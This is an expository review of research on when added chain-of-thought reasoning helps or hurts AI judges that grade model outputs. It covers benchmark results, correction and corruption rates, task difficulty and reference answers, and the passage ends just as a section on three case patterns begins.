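# When extra reasoning makes an AI judge less accurate: task difficulty, confidence and other predictors

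## What harmful overthinking is and how it is measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers now often have a second language model, called a judge, grade the first one's output. Developers use judges to rank models on leaderboards, pick the best of several candidate answers, and provide the reward signal for training new models.

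A judge can compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, mark a single answer right or wrong, or give a score. When marking an answer right or wrong, it sometimes has a reference answer (a trusted correct answer). For example, *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had 16 small models mark solutions from eight problem sets as correct or incorrect, and score summaries and conversations from 1 to 5.

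An AI judge can give a fast verdict, with no written reasoning before it, or a reasoned verdict, after writing out its reasoning. Laddha and colleagues allowed ten tokens for a fast verdict and up to 8,192 for a reasoned one. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed a judge with 8 billion parameters at 0.12 seconds for a fast verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one. The reasoning gain is the accuracy of reasoned verdicts minus the accuracy of fast verdicts on the same items. It is positive on average, but on some items the reasoning turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

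Researchers mostly measure this on three sets of paired answers.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The prompts cover ordinary chat, trickier chat, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). A judge earns a point when it prefers the better answer, so random guessing scores about 50%.

For *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan, Zhuang and colleagues took hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, sampled several responses to each from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and kept 350 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. The judge evaluates each pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

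*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 pairs of answers that often differ subtly in content, and each answer has a concise, a detailed and a formatted version. The benchmark's Easy, Normal and Hard scores depend on whether style favours the right answer, neither answer or the wrong one, not on how hard the question is.

### Three things called overthinking

Authors use the word "overthinking" loosely. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, uses it in a single sentence for both redundant reasoning and reasoning that lowers accuracy. It helps to distinguish between wasted tokens, changed verdicts and net losses in accuracy.

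Some overthinking wastes tokens without making answers less accurate. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, first define overthinking by length, as the extra text a model produces on questions it already answers correctly without reasoning. They found that models took five to twenty times longer on simple questions for little or no improvement. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, asked questions such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, used about 1,600 tokens per question on their simple set, and its accuracy rose only from 95.9% to 98.1%.

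In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for changed verdicts on individual items in models that solve problems about images. They cut each chain of reasoning after every step and made the model answer from the part written so far. If any early cut gave the right answer but the finished chain gave a wrong one, they counted the item as harmful overthinking. This happened to a model called MM-Eureka on 11.3% of the questions in MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The model still scored higher with reasoning (48.2%) than without it (38.6%).

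A concern with the method is that, with dozens of cuts, a model that is only guessing will hit the right answer somewhere by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet they found a lower rate there (11%) than on questions with free-form answers (24%). This is somewhat persuasive, although the free-form questions may be harder. It would be less persuasive for a judge that picks between two answers, because a random guess is right half the time.

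Extra reasoning can lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a medical multiple-choice question from JudgeBench. With reasoning mode off, the judge correctly preferred answer B. With it on, the same model argued that the question was mainly about vibration sense and a tuning fork, faulted B for missing this, and chose A.

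Extra reasoning is harmful, in the sense that matters for a judge, when it lowers accuracy over a set of items. A single case of second-guessing a correct answer doesn't establish this, because the same habit may correct wrong answers on other items. Measuring harm therefore requires counting changes in both directions. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) call changes from right to wrong negative flips and changes from wrong to right positive flips. When the ratio of negative to positive flips is above one, reasoning loses more correct answers than it gains.

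### The arithmetic of gain and loss

Let p be the accuracy of the fast verdicts. Let c, the correction rate, be the share of wrong fast verdicts that become right after reasoning, and let h, the corruption rate, be the share of right fast verdicts that become wrong. After reasoning, the judge keeps p(1 − h) of its correct verdicts and adds (1 − p)c new ones. Subtract the p it started with, and what remains is

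reasoning gain = (1 − p)c − ph

Reasoning therefore hurts whenever h/c is greater than (1 − p)/p.

Suppose a judge repairs half of its wrong verdicts and spoils one in twenty of its right ones (c = 0.5, h = 0.05). On 2,000 easy items with p = 0.95, it starts with 100 wrong verdicts and 1,900 right ones. It repairs 50 and spoils 95, a net loss of 45 verdicts and a reasoning gain of −2.25 points. On 2,000 harder items with p = 0.60, it repairs 400 verdicts and spoils 60, a gain of +17 points. Its reasoning is equally reliable in both cases, but the easy items give it fewer wrong verdicts to repair and more right ones to spoil.

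So reasoning can lower accuracy on easy items even when the judge rarely spoils a correct verdict. The gain is zero when fast accuracy equals c/(c + h), which is about 91% for this judge. Above that level, reasoning lowers accuracy. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a corruption rate of about one in two hundred is enough to cancel the benefit. Whether reasoning does hurt on easy items has to be measured, because both rates can change with difficulty, and a judge may well spoil fewer verdicts when the right answer is plain.

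*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) derives the same identity for self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends it to repeated rounds. In the second paper's experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct, c and h stayed nearly constant from round to round. When these rates are constant, accuracy tends towards c/(c + h) regardless of where it started, so a model that starts above that level becomes less accurate by revising.

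Wu and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B model to give both kinds of verdict and recorded which kind was right on each item. The rates below, calculated from their counts, give the values of the terms for judges.

| Benchmark | Verdicts | Fast accuracy (p) | Correction rate (c) | Corruption rate (h) | Reasoning gain | Fast accuracy at which the gain would be zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 5,970 | 87.6% | 90.9% | 7.7% | +4.5 points | 92.2% |
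| RM-Bench | 7,962 | 80.2% | 60.4% | 5.2% | +7.8 points | 92.1% |
| JudgeBench | 700 | 64.6% | 72.6% | 28.1% | +7.6 points | 72.1% |

On JudgeBench, reasoning turned more than a quarter of the correct fast verdicts wrong, but it still raised accuracy by 7.6 points because over a third of the fast verdicts had been wrong to begin with. On RewardBench, it spoiled far fewer correct verdicts but also raised accuracy less. Ranking the benchmarks by corruption rate, the share of correct verdicts that reasoning makes wrong, would therefore be misleading about the net effect, since JudgeBench would rank worst despite its larger gain.

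Counting flips also helps check published figures. Zhou and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 competition problems, raising its reasoning allowance to 16,000 tokens. Beyond 8,000 tokens, they count 61 negative flips (from correct to incorrect) and 43 positive ones (from incorrect to correct), so the model must have ended with fewer correct answers than it had at 8,000. Yet they report that accuracy rose over that range, from 53.8% to 54.9%, which contradicts the flip counts. This casts doubt on their main finding that negative flips overtake positive ones at roughly 7,000 tokens. Reported accuracy peaks at 12,000 tokens and then falls by 0.9 percentage points.

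### What a fair comparison needs

Both accuracies should come from the same model, with the same prompt and sampling settings, but few studies meet all three conditions. If the model, prompt or settings differ, the difference in accuracy reflects more than the effect of reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, come close to isolating the effect of reasoning. They used Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning switched on or off, and kept the same prompt format and a temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token) of 0.6 in both modes. But their non-reasoning prompt still asks for a short explanation before the verdict, so they compared a little reasoning with a lot. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used the same prompt content in both modes and showed each pair in both orders, but set the temperature to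 0.7 for fast verdicts and 0.6 for reasoned ones. Wu and colleagues use the cleanest switch, a single extra word at the end of the prompt. However, they had specially trained their model for both modes, and an ordinary judge might behave differently.

Laddha and colleagues' fast and reasoned modes differ in more than the amount of reasoning. The fast prompt tells the judge to attend only to the final answer, while the reasoned prompt asks for step-by-step work. Their Qwen3 judges also sample at random only in the reasoned mode. When Microsoft's Phi-4 falls from 89.55% to 87.17% with reasoning, some of that loss may come from the different instructions. (They report the change as +2.38 because they subtract reasoned accuracy from fast accuracy; as a gain from reasoning, it is −2.38.) Some models can't be compared this way at all. Phi-4-Reasoning always reasons, and uses up a ten-token limit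 before it reaches a verdict.

The comparison must also pair the verdicts item by item, because two overall accuracies give only the net gain. A gain of 4.5 points could come from reasoning that corrected 269 verdicts and made none wrong, or, as Wu and colleagues found on RewardBench, from reasoning that corrected 671 and made 402 wrong. Only the paired counts show how much a user could gain in accuracy by knowing when to skip the reasoning.

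Chance can also make reasoning look harmful. Suppose that reasoning has no effect, and that a judge gets each item right nine times in ten in either mode, at random. If one fast run is compared with one reasoned run, 10% of the right fast verdicts will appear spoiled and 90% of the wrong ones will appear repaired. The net gain is zero (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1), but a researcher who looked only at the spoiled verdicts would report a corruption rate of 10%. Running each mode several times provides a baseline by showing how often the fast judge disagrees with itself. Wu and colleagues list eight sampling repetitions in their evaluation settings. Without such a baseline, some unknown part of the 28.1% on JudgeBench may be random variation.

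Chance can also bias the measured gain when researchers select items by their outcome. If a researcher keeps only the items that the fast judge got right in one run, p equals 1 on that selection and the gain equals −h, which cannot be positive. Reasoning will look harmful on these "easy" items even if it is harmless, so researchers should use separate runs to sort items by difficulty and to measure the gain.

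A small loss in accuracy is hard to detect on a small benchmark. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the 2.25-point loss in the worked example would be a net loss of about eight pairs, with roughly seventeen spoiled and nine repaired. That is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, too few to rule out chance. Zhou and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times to put intervals around their flip ratios. At 6,000 tokens the interval ran from 0.71 to 1.05, which is compatible with either a net gain or a small net loss.

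Despite these flaws, there is little doubt that reasoning helps judges on average. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 4.5 to 8.3 points for three sizes of Qwen3, and Jayarao and colleagues report a gain of about ten points on RewardBench. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures consistency, though a judge can be consistent and still wrong. Most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation, but a few of the strongest held steady or improved on the harder comparisons.

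The results of Laddha and colleagues are more mixed. Of the 13 judges they could run both with and without reasoning, seven had higher overall accuracy with reasoning and six had lower. Fast accuracy was above 86% for five of the six that got worse, but for only one of the seven that improved. Reasoning is more likely to hurt a judge that is already accurate, because it has more correct verdicts to lose and fewer errors to fix, but 13 judges with mismatched prompts are not enough to confirm this pattern. Reasoning helps on average, but it is still unclear for which items and which judges it does not.

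## Easy and hard items

By the arithmetic above, extra reasoning is most likely to reduce accuracy on easy items, where the judge makes few mistakes without it and so has few to correct. To test this, researchers have to sort items by difficulty, and different methods often sort the same items differently.

### Ways to define difficulty

Some benchmarks, such as *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), sort their tasks into easy, medium and hard. *AgentJudgeBench* tests whether judges can tell if an AI agent has called its software tools correctly. On one set of agent outputs, GPT-5's agreement with the automatic marking fell from 87.3% on easy tasks to 73.3% on hard ones. When the judge could see the correct answer, it fell less, from 86.0% to 76.9%.

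*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead sorted translations by the scores human experts had given them.

Difficulty can also mean how much judges disagree. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models mark answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. Each model ran with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 versions of the judge. All 60 agreed on 429 items, at least 90% agreed on another 124, and the remaining 47 counted as ambiguous.

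Difficulty can also depend on the underlying problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that solved it, averaged over 15 models with 64 attempts each.

A problem that is hard to solve may be easy to judge. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are very hard to answer, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges the correct answers, and the judges were unanimous on 71.5% of the items. Some problems are easier to check than to solve even without a reference answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were generally better at checking answers to the kinds of problem they could solve, but that Sudoku puzzles were much easier to check than one would expect from how hard they were to solve.

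Humans and AI judges also find different things hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 open models on 1,600 news summaries, each rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A statistical model predicted each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and which of the four qualities was being rated. An item counted as hard for a group when that group's ratings were far from the predictions. Hardness for humans barely correlated with hardness for AI judges (r = 0.145), and using only the larger AI judges did not strengthen the correlation. The AI judges had relatively more trouble with consistency, and the humans with coherence. The measure captures erratic ratings, which are not always wrong, but the result is still a reason not to assume that items people find easy are easy for an AI judge.

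### Why the judge's own verdicts can't define "easy"

Classifying items as easy when the judge's fast verdict was right makes reasoning look harmful on those items even when it is harmless, as noted above. It also makes reasoning look helpful on the remaining items, because changing a wrong verdict between two options always corrects it.

Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on half of the items and 60% of the time on the other half, with or without reasoning. One fast run gets 77.5% of the items right. If the researcher labels the items it got right as easy and runs the judge on them again with reasoning, it will get 81.5% of them right. This is an apparent loss of 18.5 points, because the first run scored 100% on those items by definition. If "easy" instead means right in four fast runs out of four, the apparent loss is still 9.8 points. A fresh fast run on the same items would also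 score 81.5% (or 90.2% under the stricter rule). With that run as the baseline, the measured gain would correctly be zero.

Using many judges to define difficulty can introduce a different circularity. When at least 90% of their 60 judges agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the correct one. On the 429 unanimous items, every judge was therefore right by definition, whatever its level of reasoning effort. They found that lower effort did not affect accuracy, but on more than two thirds of their items it could not have done. (Their low setting also still allowed some reasoning, so they did not test fast verdicts.)

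Zhou, Xu and colleagues' measure avoids both problems because it depends on attempts to solve the task, not on anyone's verdict about an answer.

### The RM-Bench tiers

RM-Bench's widely used tiers, which include Easy and Hard, have little to do with difficulty. Wu and colleagues motivate their work by comparing two kinds of reward model (a model that rates answers, often to provide a training signal) on this benchmark. Scalar reward models output only a number for each answer, while generative ones write out an evaluation first. The scalar models did better on the Easy tier, and the generative models did better on the Hard tier. Wu and colleagues conclude that quick pattern-matching suits simple cases and deliberate reasoning suits complex ones.

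The tiers reflect whether style favours the right answer. Liu and colleagues compare every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, so the same questions appear in every tier. A model that rates answers higher just for being long and formatted will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

Many scalar models show this pattern. INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 91.8% on Easy and 44.8% on Hard, which is worse than guessing. Its high Easy score may reflect a tendency to favor elaborate answers more than an ability to judge answers well.

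The reasoning and scalar models in this comparison also differ in size and training. The best reasoning models don't score lower than scalar models on Easy items. BR-RM-Qwen-14B scored 92.0%, slightly above every scalar model in Wu and colleagues' detailed RM-Bench results.

A fairer test is to run one model in both modes, as Wu and colleagues did with their own judge.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
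|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 91.8% | 76.1% | 44.8% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 92.0% | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Wu and colleagues' 8B judge, fast verdicts | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| Wu and colleagues' 8B judge, reasoned verdicts | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% |

In this comparison, the reasoning gain was largest on Easy (10.1 points) and smallest on Hard (5.9 points). The smaller 4B judge showed the same order. The fast 8B judge was slightly less accurate on Easy than on Hard, so the tier names are reversed for that judge. RM-Bench therefore does not support the idea that reasoning reduces accuracy on easy items. It mostly shows that some scalar models have a strong bias towards elaborate answers.

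### Reasoning models as translation evaluators

Zhan and colleagues claim that reasoning models "overthink" easy translations. They used data from WMT24, an annual machine translation competition, covering English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. Human experts had marked the errors in each translation and graded their severity. Zhan and colleagues asked four reasoning models to do the same: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B and two smaller models trained on R1's outputs. A fixed rule then turned the errors into a score, usually deducting 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

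The headline figures average two measures of the model's agreement with the experts, one for ranking whole translation systems and one for ranking individual translations.

They report three main findings about the models' reasoning:

- The median number of thinking tokens stayed about the same whatever score the experts had given. The exception was at the extremes, where the experts' scores were very high or very low. There, verdicts that agreed with the experts had taken more thinking than verdicts that did not.
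- More thinking did not mean better evaluation. QwQ thought the most, but it was not the strongest evaluator.
- Where a reasoning model had an ordinary counterpart, they compared the two across languages and both kinds of ranking. The reasoning model did worse in nearly half of the settings.

They then retrained three of the models to think in a shorter, more structured way, and called the result ThinMQM. From human annotations for the previous year's competition, they built 11,960 examples in which the "thinking" simply lists the errors by severity and adds up the deductions. Training on these examples cut the amount of thinking about 35-fold. With QwQ, the time needed to evaluate 1,000 translations fell from 12 minutes to 40 seconds. Agreement with the experts rose for every model:

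| Model | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 68.3 | 72.2 | +3.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.9 | 70.8 | +5.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.1 | 69.8 | +8.7 |

This is good evidence that long reasoning is often unnecessary for evaluating translations, but much weaker evidence that reasoning makes verdicts on easy items worse.

Flat token counts are evidence of wasted reasoning, which doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. To show harm, Zhan and colleagues would have had to compare accuracy with and without reasoning at each level of difficulty, but they compared the reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts only by language and type of ranking.

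A human score is also a doubtful measure of difficulty, because it measures translation quality. A terrible translation is probably easy to judge, while a nearly perfect one may be hard because the judge has to rule out small mistakes, and the retrained QwQ differed most from the experts on minor errors. When researchers vary difficulty more directly, reasoning length does change. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), models compared pairs of social media posts for content moderation. They used more reasoning tokens when the two posts were similarly offensive, so that offensiveness could not decide the comparison.

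The retraining shortened the reasoning, but it also taught the models which errors human experts mark and how to add them up. Without a model trained on the same annotations that still reasons at length, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from shorter reasoning. The largest gain also came from a very low starting point. Before retraining, the two smallest models got exactly the same scores for ranking individual translations (42.9%, 68.0% and 43.5% in the three language pairs) whichever prompt they used, as would be expected if their ratings were no more useful than calling every pair of translations a tie.

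The reasoning models often reported errors in translations that the experts considered flawless, though retraining reduced this problem. This is the closest thing to evidence that reasoning did harm. It could be overthinking, but Zhan and colleagues do not show that the ordinary models invented fewer errors.

### Judging mathematics

Earlier work on mathematics found that AI judges are less accurate on harder problems. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, showed eight judges two answers to the same problem and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. Llama 3.1 70B judged 90% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 61% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

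Much of this difference comes from the mix of right and wrong answers. The best judges were over 95% accurate when both answers were right, which happens more often on easy problems. On pairs with exactly one right answer, five of the eight judges did better on the competition problems (MATH) than on the school problems (GSM8K). Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, scored 79.6% on MATH and 76.9% on GSM8K. The judges also tended to favour the stronger model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

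Zhou, Xu and colleagues later measured the two kinds of mistake separately, using problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. As problems got easier, ordinary judges became more likely to accept right answers, but not consistently more likely to catch wrong ones. Two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode turned on improved at both. This suggests that longer reasoning can help a judge find mistakes on easy problems, contrary to the overthinking explanation. But the ordinary judges also wrote a short explanation before their verdicts, so the comparison is between some reasoning and more reasoning.

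### Is harm confined to easy items?

The best evidence that reasoning hurts on easy items comes from Laddha and colleagues. On mathematics, where their top judges were 92–97% accurate, fast verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for 8 of the 13 judges they could test in both modes. Where fast verdicts were more accurate, the difference was typically 2 to 7 points on a given problem set. But the two modes used different prompts. The judges could also see the reference answer, so they often only had to compare two numbers. The drop in accuracy may be due to that kind of task as much as to how easy it was.

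Jayarao and colleagues' comparison is better matched because they used the same prompt content in both modes. They report how often each mode was right when the other was wrong. The rates below, calculated from their percentages, cover three RewardBench categories.

| Category | Fast accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 56% | 1.9% | +0.8 points |
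| Reasoning | 81.6% | 90% | 2.1% | +14.9 points |
| Chat Hard | 60.2% | 57% | 6.6% | +18.6 points |

Reasoning repaired about the same share of errors in Chat as in Chat Hard, but Chat had far fewer errors to repair. Reasoning did not lower accuracy in Chat because it also corrupted a smaller share of correct verdicts. If the corruption rate had been as high as in Chat Hard, accuracy in Chat would have fallen by about 3.6 points. As the previous section suggested, reasoning seems less likely to overturn a correct verdict when the right answer is plain. Zhang and colleagues similarly found, when they read individual cases, that the two modes usually agreed on simple factual questions.

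Extra reasoning can also make a judge less accurate on hard items. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, Wu and colleagues' 4B judge was right 63.6% of the time with fast verdicts and 58.0% of the time with reasoned ones. The fast verdicts included many errors that reasoning could have corrected, but reasoning changed more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests more recent models as judges of recordings of AI agents using a computer. More reasoning generally made GPT-5.6 judges better, but it tended to make two of the three versions worse at deciding whether a step towards the goal was feasible. This was one of the hardest judgments in the test. The best judge scored 61.9 on it, against 91.6 for humans, and human annotators agreed less about it than about most of the other questions. The problem seems to be that the judges become more likely to call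 a step feasible as they reason more. GPT-5.6 Sol called 9.7% of the steps infeasible with no reasoning, but only 5.1% with maximum reasoning.

Reasoning may instead help most on items of middling difficulty and do little at either end. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found this pattern in puzzle solving, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on simple puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on the most complex ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested questions about what people believe about each other's beliefs, and found that extra reasoning made no significant difference on the easier tests and hurt performance on the most complex one.

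On very hard items, a judge that can't tell two answers apart still picks the right one half the time, whereas a model that can't solve a puzzle scores zero. If the judge guesses again after reasoning, it will correct half of its wrong verdicts and spoil half of its right ones, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Very hard items can therefore produce a high corruption rate with no net harm. This may partly explain why reasoning spoiled so many correct verdicts on JudgeBench while still raising accuracy overall.

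Evidence from judges supports the middle-difficulty view well for easy items but only weakly for hard ones. In Jayarao and colleagues' results, the gain from reasoning nearly disappears on easy chat but is largest in the hardest of the three categories. Even that category may not be hard enough to show a decline, since the fast judge was still right 60% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues offer some indirect support. When they used judges to filter answers to mathematics problems, GPT-4o had little advantage over the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B on either the easiest or the hardest problems. If reasoning works like extra ability, it should also matter most on problems of middle difficulty. Results sorted by the judge's initial confidence, discussed below, also show the fast judge's deficit in the middle range.

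Extra reasoning probably reduces accuracy on some hard items as well as some easy ones. Outside Laddha and colleagues' mathematics results, the clearest losses come from judgments that the models found hard. Reasoning helps least on easy items, so skipping it there loses little accuracy.

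## Verdicts that must be worked out, verdicts that can be read off, and matters of taste

Two items of similar difficulty can require different kinds of work from a judge. If the judge is given the correct answer, say 42, it can read the verdict off the text by checking whether the solution ends in 42. Without that reference answer, it has to work out the verdict by solving the problem or checking the solution's steps. Other items, such as which of two poems is better, have no correct answer.

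### Opposite results on mathematics

Two studies from 2026 tested some of the same Qwen3 models as judges of mathematics and reached opposite conclusions about reasoning.

Laddha and colleagues had two "student" models, one strong and one weaker, answer 32,412 questions from eight problem sets. Each judge then marked all 64,824 answers, and a program checked the marking by comparing each student's final answer with the official one. On the three mathematics sets, fast verdicts were more accurate for 8 of 13 judges.

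The three general reasoning sets are HellaSwag, which involves choosing the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday event; WinoGrande, which involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to; and TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On these sets, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate with reasoning. The largest change for a capable judge was on WinoGrande, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.43% to 94.55%. Laddha and colleagues conclude that fast verdicts suit tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, and that reasoning suits the rest.

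In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They ran Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, a newer set that also covers factual errors and precise instruction-following. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little in safety and knowledge, where it sometimes lowered accuracy.

Their non-reasoning judges still wrote a short explanation, but this can't account for the result. Jayarao and colleagues, whose non-reasoning judges gave only a verdict, also found a large gain from reasoning on RewardBench's mathematics and code.

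The most likely explanation is that Laddha and colleagues' judge sees a reference answer as well as the question and the student's answer. In mathematics, the reference is a full worked solution where the problem set provides one. Zhang and colleagues' judges see only the question and two competing answers.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a verdict that must be worked out. A JudgeBench problem depended on how many factors of 7 there are in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7, and 49 contributes an extra factor, so the total is eight. With reasoning off, the judge preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, even though that answer had miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning on, the judge counted the factors, found the mistake and chose the other answer. The judge would have had little to work out if it had been given the correct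 total.

### Does the reference answer explain the difference?

The two studies share three judges, which helps rule out the type of model as an explanation for why reasoning helped in one study and hurt in the other. When the judges had a reference answer, reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's score by an average of 2.6 points across the mathematics sets and Qwen3-8B's by 2.1 points. Zhang and colleagues found that the same two models were among those that benefited most from reasoning in mathematics and coding.

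The tasks also differ in other ways, however. Laddha and colleagues' judges mark one answer at a time, while Zhang and colleagues' judges compare two. JudgeBench's mathematics problems come from competitions, whereas most of Laddha and colleagues' mathematics questions are school-level word problems.

A judge's accuracy without reasoning also matters. All eight judges that lost accuracy on mathematics with reasoning had averaged above 94% without it, and all five that gained had averaged below 90%. A judge that is already accurate has few mistakes to correct and many correct verdicts to lose, so this pattern would be expected whatever the reason for the high starting accuracy. A reference answer may therefore make reasoning unhelpful simply by raising the judge's starting accuracy.

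Neither study separates these explanations. Separating them would require running the same items in both modes, with and without the reference answer, and comparing the correction and corruption rates. If the reference only makes the items easier, the corruption rate should stay the same or fall. If reasoning leads the judge away from an answer it could have copied, the corruption rate should rise.

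Laddha and colleagues describe errors of the second sort. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it used reasoning. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the student's working, found the steps plausible and reached the wrong verdict, in effect replacing a simple comparison with a poor derivation. Laddha and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether stronger judges did the same.

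### The general reasoning sets also had reference answers

Laddha and colleagues found different results for mathematics and general reasoning. Access to the correct answer cannot explain the difference, because the judge is given it in both cases. In the general reasoning sets, the correct answer is a letter such as B, and the judge only needs to find the student's choice and compare it with that letter.

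The table below, calculated from their results for the 13 judges, suggests that the difference has more to do with inaccurate fast verdicts than with a need to reason. The second column gives the accuracy of a judge that calls every answer correct. The next two give the highest score among the 13 judges in each mode. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of multiple-choice science questions.

| Problem set | Calling everything correct | Best fast judge | Best reasoned judge | Judges hurt by reasoning | Median reasoning gain |
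|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 7 of 13 | −0.4 points |
| GSM-Plus | 70% | 97.7% | 96.2% | 7 of 13 | −2.7 points |
| MATH | 63% | 94.1% | 93.5% | 8 of 13 | −0.7 points |
| ARC-Easy | 85% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 5 of 13 | +0.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 81% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 4 of 13 | +0.3 points |
| HellaSwag | 61% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 5 of 13 | +0.3 points |
| WinoGrande | 73% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 4 of 13 | +4.5 points |
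| TruthfulQA | 60% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 3 of 13 | +3.2 points |

On every set, the best judge without reasoning and the best judge with reasoning are within 1.6 points of each other. Laddha and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's 23-point gain from reasoning on WinoGrande to pronouns, which they think a judge must work through step by step. But without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 93.8% on WinoGrande, and even the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.9%. Qwen3-4B's verdicts without reasoning were unusually poor on this set, slightly less accurate than if it had called every answer correct.

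Qwen2.5-7B had a similar problem. Its fast verdicts were 97.5% accurate on GSM8K, where it had to match numbers, but 60.8% accurate on ARC-Easy, where it had to match a letter. Reasoning raised its ARC-Easy accuracy to 85.9%. Whether a verdict can be read off therefore depends partly on the judge. A bare letter may be harder to use than a number because the judge has to connect it to an option in the question and then to the student's answer.

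The top scores on some sets are also suspiciously low. With reasoning, eight judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 87.3% and 88.0% on ARC-Easy, only about three points better than calling everything correct. Judges that are given the right letter should do much better. Laddha and colleagues note that their top judges share most of their mistakes, but errors by the marking program would produce the same pattern. The program has to extract the student's choice from free text, and if it sometimes picks the wrong letter, every good judge will appear to fail on those items, which would hide differences between judging with and without reasoning.

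### Other weaknesses in the comparison

The fast and reasoned prompts both tell the judge to focus only on the final answer and ignore the student's working, so that instruction can't explain why fast verdicts do better on mathematics. The prompts differ in their token budgets and the required format of the verdict, and only the reasoned prompt asks for an explanation.

Random sampling can't fully explain the loss of accuracy on mathematics either. The Qwen3 judges used it only when reasoning, but five of the eight judges that lost accuracy belong to other families and didn't use it in either mode.

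Results at only two budgets, 10 and 8,192 tokens, don't show whether accuracy falls gradually as the judge writes more or drops once it writes anything at all. Laddha and colleagues suggest testing budgets of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. If most of the loss appeared at 64 tokens, long reasoning would not be the cause.

One problem set, GSM-Plus, also has a large influence on the overall scores. The scores match an average over all the answers, which gives larger sets more weight, although Laddha and colleagues describe a simple average of the eight sets. GSM-Plus supplies about a third of the questions and accounts for roughly nine tenths of Phi-4's overall loss of 2.38 points. Phi-4 lost 6.7 points on GSM-Plus, but less than one point on either of the other mathematics sets. The loss may be due to something particular to GSM-Plus's altered problems, so the result is weaker evidence about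 mathematics in general than one would expect from the number of items.

### Three patterns in individual cases

Zhang and colleagues also read individual verdicts to see when reasoning made a difference. They describe three patterns.

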